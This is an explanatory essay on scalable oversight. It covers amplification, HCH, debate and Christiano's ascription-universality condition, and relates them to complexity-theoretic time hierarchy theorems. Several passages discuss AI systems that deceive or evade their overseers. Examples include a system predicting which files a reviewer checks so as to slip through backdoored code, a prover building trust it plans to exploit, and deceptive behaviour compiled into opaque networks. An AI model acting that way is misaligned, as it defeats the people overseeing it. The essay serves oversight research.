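# Overseers with larger computing budgets: the complexity-theoretic assumptions behind amplification and debate

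## Background: budgets, verifiers and oversight

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how a person, or a weaker AI system, can evaluate the work of a more capable system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) attributes the difficulty partly to resources, since the overseer has far fewer than the system and cannot reproduce the computation it has to assess. Most proposals therefore have other AI systems help the overseer, and this help also takes computing time. Two of the best-known proposals, iterated amplification and debate, also assume that an overseer with some multiple of a system's computing budget can know, or at least check, whatever the system knows. The terms used to state this assumption come from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

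Suppose an AI system proposes a code change of twenty thousand lines, and a person must decide whether to accept it. Reading and fully understanding every line would take weeks, and a training process may need thousands of such decisions. But if someone points to four lines and explains what is wrong with them, the person can often decide in minutes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, makes the same observation about a legal contract of several thousand pages.

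### Amplification, HCH and debate

In iterated amplification, the helpers are copies of the system in training. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert splits a hard question into subquestions, passes each one to a copy of the current system, and composes an answer from the replies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes this operation as Amp(M), where a human answers a question with access to a model M. Training then teaches the model to produce in one go the answer that the human and the copies reached together, so the next round starts with better helpers. A reviewer of the pull request might ask one copy which other parts of the program call the altered functions and another whether the tests cover the failure cases. With k subquestions, the copies together use about k times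 the computation that one copy uses for an answer, and the reviewer's own time is added to that.

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised end point of that process. In Paul Christiano's definition, which is also recursive, a reviewer can put questions to a machine that answers each one exactly as the same reviewer would with access to the machine. Every imagined copy of the reviewer can then consult further copies, which gives a tree of people. If each person asks ten questions and the tree stops six levels below the top, it holds about 1.1 million people. HCH specifies what a person would conclude with enormous, well-organised help, and proponents of amplification hope that a trained model can approximate such a team with a tiny fraction of the resources. A budget for HCH is a cap on the total work in the tree.

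Debate assigns the search for flaws to an opposing AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pull request. The reviewing debater claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input, and the coding debater defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production machines run a different version from the one documented, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

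Debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, because the judge never hears of a flaw that the opponent cannot find. Irving and colleagues put this claim at the centre of their proposal and regard whether it holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

### Budgets and blow-ups

A party's budget is the number of computing steps, model calls or human judgements it may use. The choice of unit matters a lot. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts only the bits of a debate transcript that the judge has to inspect. It proves that, for any problem that efficient debate can decide, this number need grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of bits. The count excludes the debaters' own computation, which may be extremely large. Anyone who claims that "the overseer" needs more or less computation than the system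 therefore has to specify whether the overseer is the judge, the judge with a team of helpers, or the opposing AI.

The blow-up is the factor or function by which the overseer's budget must exceed the system's for a guarantee to hold. If the system uses a trillion steps (10¹²) on the pull request, a constant blow-up of 10 means the overseer needs 10¹³ steps, which is an ordinary amount of computation. If the overseer's budget must instead be the square of the system's, the overseer needs 10²⁴ steps, which would take about 32 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second.

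Complexity theorists usually draw a much coarser distinction, between polynomial and exponential running time. For an input of length n, polynomial running time grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, while exponential running time grows like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Theorists call polynomial-time methods efficient, which is a sensible convention for many purposes, but the 32-year review above is polynomial too. Oversight that a theorem shows to be "efficient" may therefore still need more computation than any developer would pay for.

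### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,633 can try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and will succeed at the twenty-fourth, 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. This gap grows quickly with the size of the number. For a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes, the multiplication takes about 90,000 single-digit products, while trying the primes in order would take more steps than any computer could ever perform. Faster methods exist, but no known method for ordinary computers runs in polynomial time.

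The party that supplies the factors is a prover, which makes a claim and tries to get it accepted. The party that multiplies them is a verifier, which accepts or rejects the claim, usually with far less computation. In debate, the two debaters are provers on opposite sides. A good protocol lets a prover get a true claim accepted (completeness) and rarely or never lets a false claim through (soundness).

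Human verifiers get tired and make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) pairs a language model that has unlimited computing power with a person who can spend only limited effort. In its example, a conference organiser checks the claim that a schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J. This guarantee holds whatever argument the model gives, but it is weak when faults are rare. With 200 requirements and one clash, 600 random checks would still miss the clash about 5% of the time, while checking each of the 200 requirements once would find it.

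Spot checks save effort overall only when something makes errors easy to find, such as an opponent who points out the clash or a test that often exposes any error. In a standard randomised test for the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), a wrong answer passes at most half the time, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five rounds. Zhang and colleagues show a similar case where five small checks meet their error targets and one full recalculation with the same effort does not. However, they assume how much mental load each check imposes, and their simulations use language models in place of people. They also prove that extra checks have a drawback, since every round gives a tired reviewer another chance to reject a true claim.

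Some questions in a code review, such as whether a new feature does what the customer wanted, have no mechanical test. Theorists represent such questions with an oracle, a black box that answers a query in one step. In the formal model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a machine stands for a plan or set of instructions, and each query to the oracle stands for a human judgement. The verifier's own steps and its requests for human judgement are counted separately, because a protocol can require few of one and an impractical number of the other. The model also treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues allow the human to make mistakes, which is closer to an actual code review.

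### P, NP and PSPACE

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One example is whether a guest list contains the same name twice, which a computer can decide by sorting the list and comparing neighbouring names.

NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In Sudoku, for example, completing a hard grid may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by going through its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. (Strictly speaking, the classes concern how running time grows with problem size, so the example needs a version of Sudoku with ever larger grids.) Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier that can solve the problem itself doesn't need the proof.

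PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A computer can play out one sequence of moves, clear the board, and play out the next, so it needs little memory but a great deal of time. A short proof that the first player can force a win is hard to imagine, because the winning plan has to cover every reply the other player might make at every turn. Irving and colleagues add the example of counting the primes below a very large number. Each candidate is easy to test and the running total takes little memory, but there are exponentially many candidates.

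Research on amplification and debate uses complexity classes to rank oversight tasks by difficulty. P corresponds to a code change that the reviewer could have written, and NP to one that the reviewer could not have written but can confirm when shown it. PSPACE, the class associated with debate, corresponds to changes whose flaws are themselves hard to judge, so that an objection needs a rebuttal and the rebuttal needs an answer. Irving and colleagues say that they mean this as an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Caution is also warranted because nobody has proved that these classes differ, or even that P is smaller than PSPACE, although nearly all complexity theorists believe that they do.

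### Three things called simulation

Writers on oversight use the word "simulation" for quite different activities, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One is for the overseer to rerun the system's computation step by step. This takes about as much computation as the original run, plus some overhead. An overseer that reruns the coding system with the same inputs and the same random choices gets the same twenty thousand lines with the same bug. It can confirm what the system produced, but not why the system produced it or whether the result is any good.

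The honest debater also needs enough computation to work out the answer. Irving and colleagues discuss debates about the outcome of a long process, such as a physical system that evolves over an enormous number of steps. The judge checks only a single step, but the honest debater must correctly state where the process stood at various points, and in general can do so only by working through the process. The debater is simulating the procedure that defines the right answer rather than the opponent's thinking. A protocol is therefore of little use if honesty requires more computation than the honest debater has.

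A system can also learn to predict the person who judges it. Christiano and colleagues train a model to predict the human's decisions so that they don't have to consult the human every time. The same ability could help a system get bad code accepted, if it can predict which files the reviewer will open. A system with a smaller computing budget than its overseer cannot rerun the overseer's deliberation step by step, but it may not need to, because a good guess at the verdict can take much less computation than the deliberation itself.

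### What it means for the larger budget to win

Suppose the reviewer, with all the helpers, now has ten times the budget of the system that wrote the code. People who say that the larger budget wins may mean that the reviewer can solve some problem that the coding system cannot, which is the kind of claim the hierarchy theorems of complexity theory establish. But that problem could be anything, so a reviewer who can solve it may still have no idea what the code does.

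They may also mean that every problem solvable within the smaller budget is solvable within the larger one. This is trivially true for one computer given more time, since it can run the old program and stop early. It is much less obvious when the overseer is a tree of people and the system is a neural network with methods of its own. Even where the claim holds, it implies only that some procedure within the larger budget solves each problem. The overseer might not have that procedure, or might not think to ask the question.

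The most demanding meaning is that the overseer, with its larger budget, knows everything that the computation with the smaller budget can be said to know. Christiano's essay *Towards formalizing universality* uses this meaning. It considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation, including beliefs that one could only infer from its behaviour. For example, a chess program that avoids a certain line of play may count as believing that the line loses. The overseer epistemically dominates the computation if an observer who learned both sets of beliefs would always go by the overseer's. In a reply to a reader, Christiano gives the case of a computer design with a hidden backdoor for attackers. If the backdoor would work, the overseer that examines the design will know about it.

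Oversight needs this last kind of winning. A reviewer who knows what the coding system knows about the code would catch a backdoor in the pull request. A rerun of the system might miss it, and so might a reviewer who can solve every programming exercise that the system can solve. Shah and colleagues call much the same requirement informed oversight. They argue that knowing everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and always being correct in endorsing such outputs, would be enough to rule out misalignment. They count as knowledge even habits that the system acquired in training and could not put into words. The requirement does not cover harm that the system had no way to foresee, which they class as a mistake to be handled by other means.

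Christiano's essay compares the hoped-for overseer to a universal computer, which can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown. Similarly, the overseer should need only slightly more power than the system it oversees. In his replies, his stated target is that an idealised overseer with budget kn should dominate the same kind of reasoner with budget n, for some constant k greater than 1.

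## Christiano's target: budget kn should dominate budget n

Christiano builds up a technical definition of "dominate" in stages in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He calls the resulting property ascription universality. He deliberately chose an awkward name because he considers the definition preliminary and wants to save better names for better definitions.

### Ascribing beliefs

A simple way to find out what the overseer, A, believes is to ask it questions in a fixed language, such as English with compound terms of any length. If A answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), then A believes that there probably are. This method would miss the beliefs of a liar or, if the language is English, of someone who speaks only Spanish. Christiano accepts this limitation because an overseer whose answers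 never reflect its knowledge would be of little use anyway.

The overseen computation, C, can be any program, and few programs answer questions in English. The essay therefore allows many ways of working out what C believes. One can feed C encoded questions and treat its outputs as answers, or ask what hidden facts would explain those outputs. One can also assume that C is trying to achieve something. For example, a chess program's moves may make most sense if it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is one turn's worth of progress).

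Another method is to examine how the output depends on the facts. If C returns 1 for 113,327 but would have returned 0 if that number had been composite, then C in some sense knows that 113,327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this method precise, because it requires reasoning about what would have happened if a mathematical truth had been false. Any of these methods can also apply to one part of a program, or to its behaviour under one condition, such as when the questions are in Spanish.

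The methods will often disagree, and Christiano does not try to pick the right one, because the overseer has to do better than all the reasonable ones. Roughly, he calls a method reasonable if it leaves the hard work to C. For example, a program that prints 89 for every input does not know how to factor 8,633. A method could factor 8,633 itself and credit the program with the answer, but the knowledge would come from the method. No exact rule distinguishes such cases, and Christiano calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

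### The dominance condition

No overseer could pass a test that required its beliefs to be more accurate than another overseer's on every question, because true information sometimes moves an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a die has landed on 3. Someone who learns only that the number is odd is better informed than someone who learns nothing, but gives 5 a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/6.

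Christiano instead compares the two sets from the standpoint of an observer with beliefs of their own. Write E for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those ascribed to the system. (If X is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, the expectation of X is just the probability of the claim.) The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

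E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Φ is something the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate of X to be. The two sides must be equal for every Φ. For example, if the observer learns that the overseer's estimate is 0.1 and the system's is 0.7, the observer's own estimate must be 0.1.

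Suppose the observer considers 80 proposed code changes, any of which might be the one under review, and X is 1 if the change under review contains a backdoor. The table gives two versions of the facts.

| Overseer's estimate | System's estimate | Code changes | Backdoors, version 1 | Backdoors, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
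| 0.1 | 0.3 | 30 | 3 | 0 |

In version 1, the condition holds whatever the observer learns about these estimates. If the observer learns only that the system's estimate is 0.7, 40 changes remain possible and 28 of them have backdoors, so the observer's estimate is 0.7. The overseer's average estimate over the same 40 changes is (30 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1)/40, which is also 0.7. If the observer learns both estimates, it should always adopt the overseer's. For example, of the ten changes that the overseer puts at 0.1 and the system at 0.7, one has a backdoor.

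In version 2, the overseer is just as well calibrated, since 4 of the 40 changes it rates at 0.1 still have backdoors. But all four are among the ten changes that the system rates at 0.7. For those ten, an observer who learns both estimates should assign a probability of 0.4 rather than the overseer's 0.1, so dominance fails. The system's estimates contain information that the overseer's lack. Oversight is supposed to rule this out, and checking only the overseer's calibration would not reveal it.

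The full condition covers every quantity and any combination of facts about the two sets of beliefs, provided that Φ is "nice". By this Christiano means something like simple to define and open in the product topology. Each set of beliefs can be pictured as an infinite table of numbers, and openness means that whenever Φ holds, finitely many entries, known to finite precision, are enough to establish it. Without some such restriction, X could depend on the overseer's own estimate of X and create a paradox.

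Dominance also depends on how a computation produces its beliefs. Two programs might output the same probability, one after a long calculation and the other because its programmer typed in a guess. The observer may trust only the calculation, even if both are right.

### A family of overseers

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some computation is always more sophisticated than the overseer. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, with one overseer A[C] for each computation C. The family is ascription universal, relative to a given observer and language, if for every C, A[C] dominates every reasonable ascription of beliefs to C.

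In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on the complexity of C, so two equally complex computations get the same overseer. In the practical version, the overseer can also use C itself as a hint. For example, if C is the training of a neural network, A[C] might be a debate in which the debaters share the network's weights and internal activations throughout training.

Christiano argues that an overseer can't satisfy the definition by ignoring any method it doesn't understand, because the observer may still have good reason to trust the method. His example is a program that searches through simple image classifiers, keeps one that works well on labelled photographs and applies it to a new photograph. The observer may not know how the classifier works, but its record is a good reason to believe it. The overseer therefore has to know what the classifier's internal steps imply about the new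 picture, such as that it contains a curve typical of dogs.

### How much larger the overseer must be

The overseer A[C] is also a computation, so someone may want to oversee it in turn. Christiano hopes that its overseer, A[A[C]], would be only slightly larger. If each layer of oversight multiplies the budget by 10, a system that uses 1,000 steps needs an overseer that uses 10⁴ steps, and the third layer needs 10⁶. If each layer instead needed the square of the budget below it, the third would need 10²⁴ steps.

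For debate, Christiano measures size in rounds. An n-round debate between perfect debaters might dominate any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation. An alternation is a switch between "there is a move" and "for every reply", as in the claim that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a winning move. The overseer therefore needs one extra round rather than k times as many, although this count excludes the work perfect debaters would have to do between rounds.

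The constant k comes from the comments below the essay, where a reader asked how much simpler than the overseer a computation had to be for the overseer to dominate it. Christiano named two targets. In the first, max-HCH with budget kn should dominate max-HCH with budget n. In the second, HCH with budget kn and some advice (a helpful string it did not have to find itself) should dominate HCH with budget n and no advice.

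Max-HCH adds an optimiser to HCH. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano defines it as the output of a learning algorithm that maximises the score given by humans who can themselves consult max-HCH. The idealised version assumes a perfect optimiser. Suppose a person in the tree needs the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. In ordinary HCH, people have to find the factors. In max-HCH, the optimiser supplies the highest-scoring answer, which a person can check by multiplying the factors. Christiano guesses in the same post that max-HCH can probably match the abilities of the learning algorithm inside it, but he is much less sure about versions based on predicting humans or on markets.

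The advice target moves the optimisation into a single step at the start. Christiano's essay uses HCH to compute two functions, Info and Answer. Info(a, Q) scores a string of text a, presumably by how much it helps with a question Q. An optimiser finds the highest-scoring string, a*, among strings about as long as the description of C. HCH then uses a* to answer the question, so A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a*). If Q is whether a code change contains a backdoor, a* might point to four particular lines.

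The length limit allows the string to contain a program about as long as C. If C used most of its budget to search for a good method, the advice could state the method, and HCH would only have to assess it. But the search for advice is far beyond any real machine, because the optimiser has to find the best string and there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits.

An optimiser that strong would also find the string most likely to mislead the people who rate it, if such a string exists. Christiano expects none of these constructions to be universal if people must handle arbitrarily complex inputs. He imagines restricting people to a small set of inputs on which they behave reasonably, and thinks further security measures might be necessary even then.

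Christiano hopes both targets hold, but he gives neither a proof nor a value for k, and nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation since. Either would first require an exact definition of "reasonable ascription". The max-HCH target also compares a process with a smaller version of itself, so applying it to a neural network would further require showing that max-HCH with a comparable budget can capture whatever the network knows.

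Christiano first asks whether a procedure would be universal with perfect optimisation. Actual training has no perfect optimiser, so he asks separately whether shared weights or interpretability tools (methods for reading a network's internal workings) are strong enough to replace perfect optimisation. He considers none of his practical proposals plausibly universal without additional mechanisms, so even a proof of the kn target would leave much work to do before anyone could rely on it.

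### Where a constant might not be enough

Christiano tests the idea on several imagined computations, with HCH as the overseer. He doesn't calculate a blow-up for any of them, but we can ask how each would affect k. In the first three, C searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly predicts the answers to a set of past questions, then applies f to new questions.

In the easiest case, f makes short chains of deductions from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow these deductions on the past questions, see how well they fit, and use Bayes' theorem to raise its confidence in the axioms. Suppose HCH starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the axiom about Bob. If the axiom holds, f should be right about his bluffs 90% of the time, and otherwise half the time. After 36 correct calls out of 40, the odds are about 2,500 to 1 in favour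 of the axiom. HCH can then apply the axiom to a new hand of poker, as f does.

A constant k looks plausible here. C has already run f on all the past questions, along with every program it rejected. If following one deduction takes a person a thousand times as much work as it takes the program, k must be large, but it does not have to grow with the size of the computation.

In the second case, physical modelling, f sets up a model of a situation, runs it forward and reads off an answer. If f models a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob in it, a reasonable method might ascribe many beliefs about them to C. To compete, HCH has to get from positions of atoms to statements about people. Christiano suggests searching for "bridging" hypotheses that link the two levels, and trusting the ones that explain many facts at once. He hopes this search is not much harder than the one that found the physical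 model, because a model that predicts facts about people must already encode part of the link.

Whether k stays constant depends on that hope. If C found its model by trying every description up to 100 bits long, and a bridge takes 120 bits, an exhaustive search for the bridge takes about a million times as long. That factor is constant if bridges are always 20 bits longer than models, but if the gap widens as the modelled system gets bigger, the factor grows exponentially with the gap. A perfect optimiser could supply the bridge as advice, so that HCH would only have to check it.

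### The log-determinant example

Christiano's third case is a style of reasoning that works but that no human uses. To predict whether the stock market will rise, f looks for a matrix M whose rows and columns secretly correspond to a list of propositions. The entry in row i and column j represents the probability that propositions i and j are both true, so each diagonal entry represents the probability of a single proposition. Known facts and logical relations constrain the entries. For example, if propositions i and j together imply k, M(i, j) can be at most M(i, k). The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which here means that the square of any weighted sum of the propositions has an expected value of at least zero. f picks the matrix that meets these constraints and has the largest log determinant (the logarithm of a single number computed from all the entries), then outputs its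 top-left entry as the forecast.

A list of three propositions is small enough to work out by hand. Let the first be that the market will rise by more than 2% today, with probability p, and the second that it will rise at all, with probability s. The third is a fact already known to be true. A rise of more than 2% is a rise, so the probability that the first two are both true is p. The matrix is then

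| | Rise over 2% | Any rise | Known fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise over 2%** | p | p | p |
| **Any rise** | p | s | s |
| **Known fact** | p | s | 1 |

and its determinant is p(s − p)(1 − s). The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3. This gives p = 1/3 and s = 2/3. The procedure has spread its belief evenly over a large rise, a small rise and no rise, without ever listing those outcomes.

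That is a sensible forecast for someone who knows nothing else, but an overseer who saw only the numbers would have trouble explaining why. With hundreds of unlabelled rows, the overseer would also have to work out what each row stands for. Christiano chose the example partly because there is a mathematical argument that such matrices tend to encode accurate beliefs. He doubts that a universal overseer could rely on that argument, because finding it might be much harder than finding f, and a version that people can understand might be much longer than f. Many good strategies may have no clear argument in their favour.

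Long arguments may require a larger k even with perfect optimisation. An optimiser can find an argument without using any of the overseer's budget, but the overseer still has to read it. Christiano concedes that the overseer's scale may have to increase for this reason, even in debate with perfect debaters.

His alternative is to trust f because it has predicted well. A Bayesian overseer can easily learn that f predicts well, but this is a complicated claim with a low prior probability, so the overseer should look for a simpler explanation. One is that f satisfies constraints that match the real propositions and also happens to predict well. Another is that the real world, under the right labelling of the rows, tends to fit matrices with higher log determinants. The second explains both facts at once, so it may end up more probable, which would give the overseer a reason to trust the other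 entries of the matrix too. Christiano calls this discussion "pretty speculative" and notes that he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would apply to it.

### Agents that design agents, and Ramanujan

Some computations can be trusted without a long record, as when a programmer trusts new code after a few tests because there were good reasons to write it that way. Christiano considers a computation in which a process f designs a new reasoning process g. If the overseer knows everything f knows, it also knows why f expects g to work. Dominating g is then the original problem again, except that the overseer starts slightly better informed.

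The effect on k depends on whether the overseer's computing requirements add or multiply. C's budget includes the steps spent on both f and g. If the overseer can spend k times as many steps on each and add the results, the total is still kn. But if it must rebuild its whole understanding of f every time it examines a step of g, each generation multiplies the computation required. With a factor of 3 per generation, twenty generations would multiply it by about 3.5 billion. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about agents that design agents, and worries much more about opaque methods that simply work.

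The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a human example of such a method. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, often explaining only that the answer had come to him, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* asks whether HCH could dominate an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepts that people reasoning in explicit verbal steps can check Ramanujan's results, but he sees no reason why such steps should reproduce the intuitions behind them.

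HCH might not have to reproduce them to trust the prover's next conjecture, since a record of thousands of correct results is strong evidence. But the record doesn't cover everything the prover knows. A prover that gave true answers to win trust it planned to exploit later would have the same record as an honest one, and dominance requires the overseer to know about that plan.

The most direct challenge to a constant k comes from a commenter on Zhu's post, who guesses that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover. This could require disentangling opaque algorithms and developing new theory, for example about how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the commenter thinks it "could easily take a super-linear (or even super-polynomial) budget". If understanding a computation of n steps took n^1.5 steps, k would have to be a million for a computation of 10¹² steps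 and a billion for one of 10¹⁸, so no constant k would be large enough for every n. The commenter offers this as a possibility and gives no example in which it provably happens.

Another comment proposes a fallback for cases where HCH screens computations for danger. HCH would treat as problematic anything it can't understand within k times the computation's budget, which keeps the overseer's budget within a constant factor of the computation's. But the overseer would then reject a Ramanujan-like prover even when the prover was honest and right, so a developer who used such a screen might have to give up some of the most capable systems.

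### Objections to the definition

Dominance depends on the observer's beliefs, which can be wrong. Christiano accepts this, arguing that people worry about AI safety because they expect something bad to happen, so a method that removes the grounds for that expectation has dealt with the problem behind the worry. Asked whether "expect" means a probability above one half, he replied that the condition is much stronger than any fixed probability. If C is doing something suspicious that A[C] can't detect, learning about it should not make the observer any more worried. The observer could learn a great deal about the beliefs of both C and A[C] and still find no reason to prefer C's. This protects only against dangers that the observer would recognise on learning about those beliefs.

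C can also get lucky by relying on an assumption that A[C] considers silly but that turns out to be true. Christiano agrees that C will sometimes trick the overseer this way, and the definition allows it because nobody could have expected the trick to work. Luck becomes a serious problem when someone selects for it. If each of a million plans has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the overseer, at least one will probably succeed, and a search might pick that one. Christiano proposes treating the whole search as C, so that the overseer has to dominate the selection as well as the resulting plan.

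The definition fails if the observer knows something that the overseer doesn't. Suppose the observer has thought of a number from 1 to 10, and the number is 7. The overseer's best estimate is 5.5, so the two sides of the equation differ, and a larger budget won't help. A reader proposed a weaker condition, that once the observer knows the overseer's estimate of X, learning more about either one's beliefs should not change the observer's estimate. The reply gave an algebraic counterexample, which can be illustrated with two sealed boxes. The overseer knows that the first box holds 10 coins and the second holds 90, but only the observer knows that the second will be opened. The overseer estimates 50 coins. When the observer learns what the overseer believes about each box, it will rightly switch from 50 to 90.

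This is a problem for the plan to restrict people to a small set of safe inputs, because the restriction cuts them off from knowledge the observer has. One would then have to judge universality from the standpoint of someone who knows less. For example, Christiano considers an assurance that an AI would seem safe to a person who knew little chemistry. He would find that mostly reassuring, since a disaster that only a chemist could foresee is a narrow kind of failure. But he also attributes the need for such assurances to a deficient definition.

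Another commenter objected to ascribing beliefs at all. A program's outputs don't determine its preferences, even if one favours simple explanations, and the commenter argued that the same is true of beliefs. Christiano's answer to a different question suggests a partial response. The question was whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. He doesn't assume there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes, and asks only which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable. Far-fetched ascriptions do no harm, because the beliefs they ascribe are easy to dominate. For example, someone may ascribe to the adding program beliefs about what pleases God, but the program has done no work that would make those beliefs accurate. This response deals with arbitrary beliefs but doesn't settle harder cases such as Alice and Bob in the atomic model, where the choice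 of ascription determines how much the overseer has to know.

Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, points out a further gap. A lookup table could reproduce all the outputs of a system that deceives its programmers. The table would be just as deceptive, but because it does no reasoning, a method that looks only at a system's internal reasoning would find no hidden beliefs in it. Hubinger argues that training can have a similar effect on real systems, especially when a powerful system trains a simpler one to imitate it. The reasoning that makes the outputs dangerous may have happened during training, with only its results left in the trained system.

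Hubinger's solution is to also count the beliefs of whatever helped create the system. The first three of Christiano's test computations already do this, since each includes the search that produced f. Including the training makes n much larger. If a network uses 10¹² steps to answer a question and its training took 10²⁵, an overseer with k = 10 needs 10¹³ steps to cover only the answer, but 10²⁶ to cover the training. Hubinger adds that even full transparency about a finished network might not guarantee universality unless researchers can make the training process equally transparent.

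## What theorems on computing time say about a larger budget

Nobody has proved or refuted Christiano's target, but complexity theorists have studied what a machine gains from extra time since Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) founded the field with *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. In complexity theory, n is the length of the input rather than a budget. In this section, t(n), or just t, is the number of steps a machine may take on an input of length n, and the question is what a machine gains from having kt steps instead of t.

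The usual machine in these theorems is the multi-tape Turing machine. It has a control unit with a fixed set of internal states and several tapes divided into squares. In one step, the machine reads the symbol under its head on each tape, writes new symbols, moves each head by at most one square and changes its state.

### The universal machine and its overhead

A universal machine takes the description of any other machine, M, as part of its input and carries out M's steps one by one. This takes extra time because the universal machine has to look up M's rules in the description before every step, which multiplies the running time by a factor that depends on M but not on how long M runs. The universal machine also has a fixed number of tapes, so it needs additional time to simulate M if M has more.

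Hartmanis and Stearns dealt with the second problem by storing all of M's tapes on one tape, with the squares under M's heads side by side. Whenever M moves its heads, the universal machine has to shift the stored symbols, so it goes over everything M has written so far. After t steps M may have written about t symbols, so simulating those t steps takes about t² steps.

A year later, Fred Hennie and Stearns found a way to do it on two tapes in about t log t steps. They left gaps between the stored symbols and grouped the squares into zones of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, going outwards from the heads. Most moves disturb only the small zones. A zone of 1,024 squares needs rearranging about once every 1,024 steps, and the rearrangement takes a number of steps proportional to 1,024. Each zone size therefore adds about t steps, and there are about log₂ t sizes. For a trillion steps (10¹²), log₂ t is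 about 40, so the simulation takes about 4 × 10¹³ steps, times a constant, compared with 10²⁴ for the older method.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The time hierarchy theorem states that machines with enough extra time can solve problems that machines with less time cannot. The proof constructs a machine, D, that disagrees with every faster machine on at least one input:

1. D receives the description of a machine M, followed by any number of meaningless padding symbols.
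2. D computes t(n) for an input of this length and sets a clock.
3. D simulates M on the very input that D received, for up to t(n) of M's steps.
4. If M answers "yes", D answers "no". If M answers "no" or runs out of time, D answers "yes".

Suppose that some machine M gave the same answers as D but needed far fewer than t steps. If D receives the description of M with enough padding, M finishes before the clock runs out and D gives the opposite answer. This contradicts the assumption that M and D agree, so no such M exists. The padding is needed because t(n) might exceed M's running time only on long inputs.

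D itself needs about t log t steps, because it has to simulate M. So there is a yes-or-no problem that a machine can solve in time proportional to t log t, but that no machine can solve in a time that becomes negligible compared with t as inputs get longer. The logarithm comes entirely from the simulation. Hartmanis and Stearns had only the slower simulation, so their theorem required the larger budget to grow faster than t². (They stated it for machines that print endless sequences of binary digits, and their D printed at least one wrong digit for every sequence on the faster machines' list.)

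The theorem also requires that D can compute its time limit without exceeding it. All the usual bounds, such as n² and 2ⁿ, meet this condition, but some strange bounds do not. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved that, for any computable way of enlarging a budget, there are budgets that can be enlarged that way without making any more problems solvable, even if the larger budget is 2 to the power of the smaller one.

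### Whether a constant factor matters

Turing machines can't solve any more problems when their time budget is multiplied by a constant, as long as the original budget is comfortably longer than the time needed to read the input. Hartmanis and Stearns proved this by packing two neighbouring squares of a tape into one square with a larger set of symbols. If the control unit also remembers the symbols close to each head, the new machine can do two of the old machine's steps at once. Repeating this ten times makes the machine about a thousand times faster, so machines with t steps and machines with 1,000t steps solve the same problems.

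However, each new square holds the contents of 1,024 old squares. If the old tape used two symbols, the new one needs 2¹⁰²⁴ symbols, or about 10³⁰⁸, and the control unit needs a rule for every one. No physical device could do this in one step, but it counts as one step in the theorem because the model doesn't limit the size of the alphabet or the control unit.

*Constant time factors do matter* (Jones 1993) proves that programs in a small programming language can solve more problems when their time budget grows by a constant factor. These programs store their data in a binary tree, which they can enter only at the root, and they have a fixed set of basic operations. They cannot invent larger symbols, so they cannot save time by packing several symbols into one. An interpreter written in the language can also run any other program in it with the same constant slowdown, so the diagonal argument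 does not need an extra logarithmic factor. For every suitable time bound t, there is therefore a constant a such that some problem can be solved in a·t steps but not in t steps.

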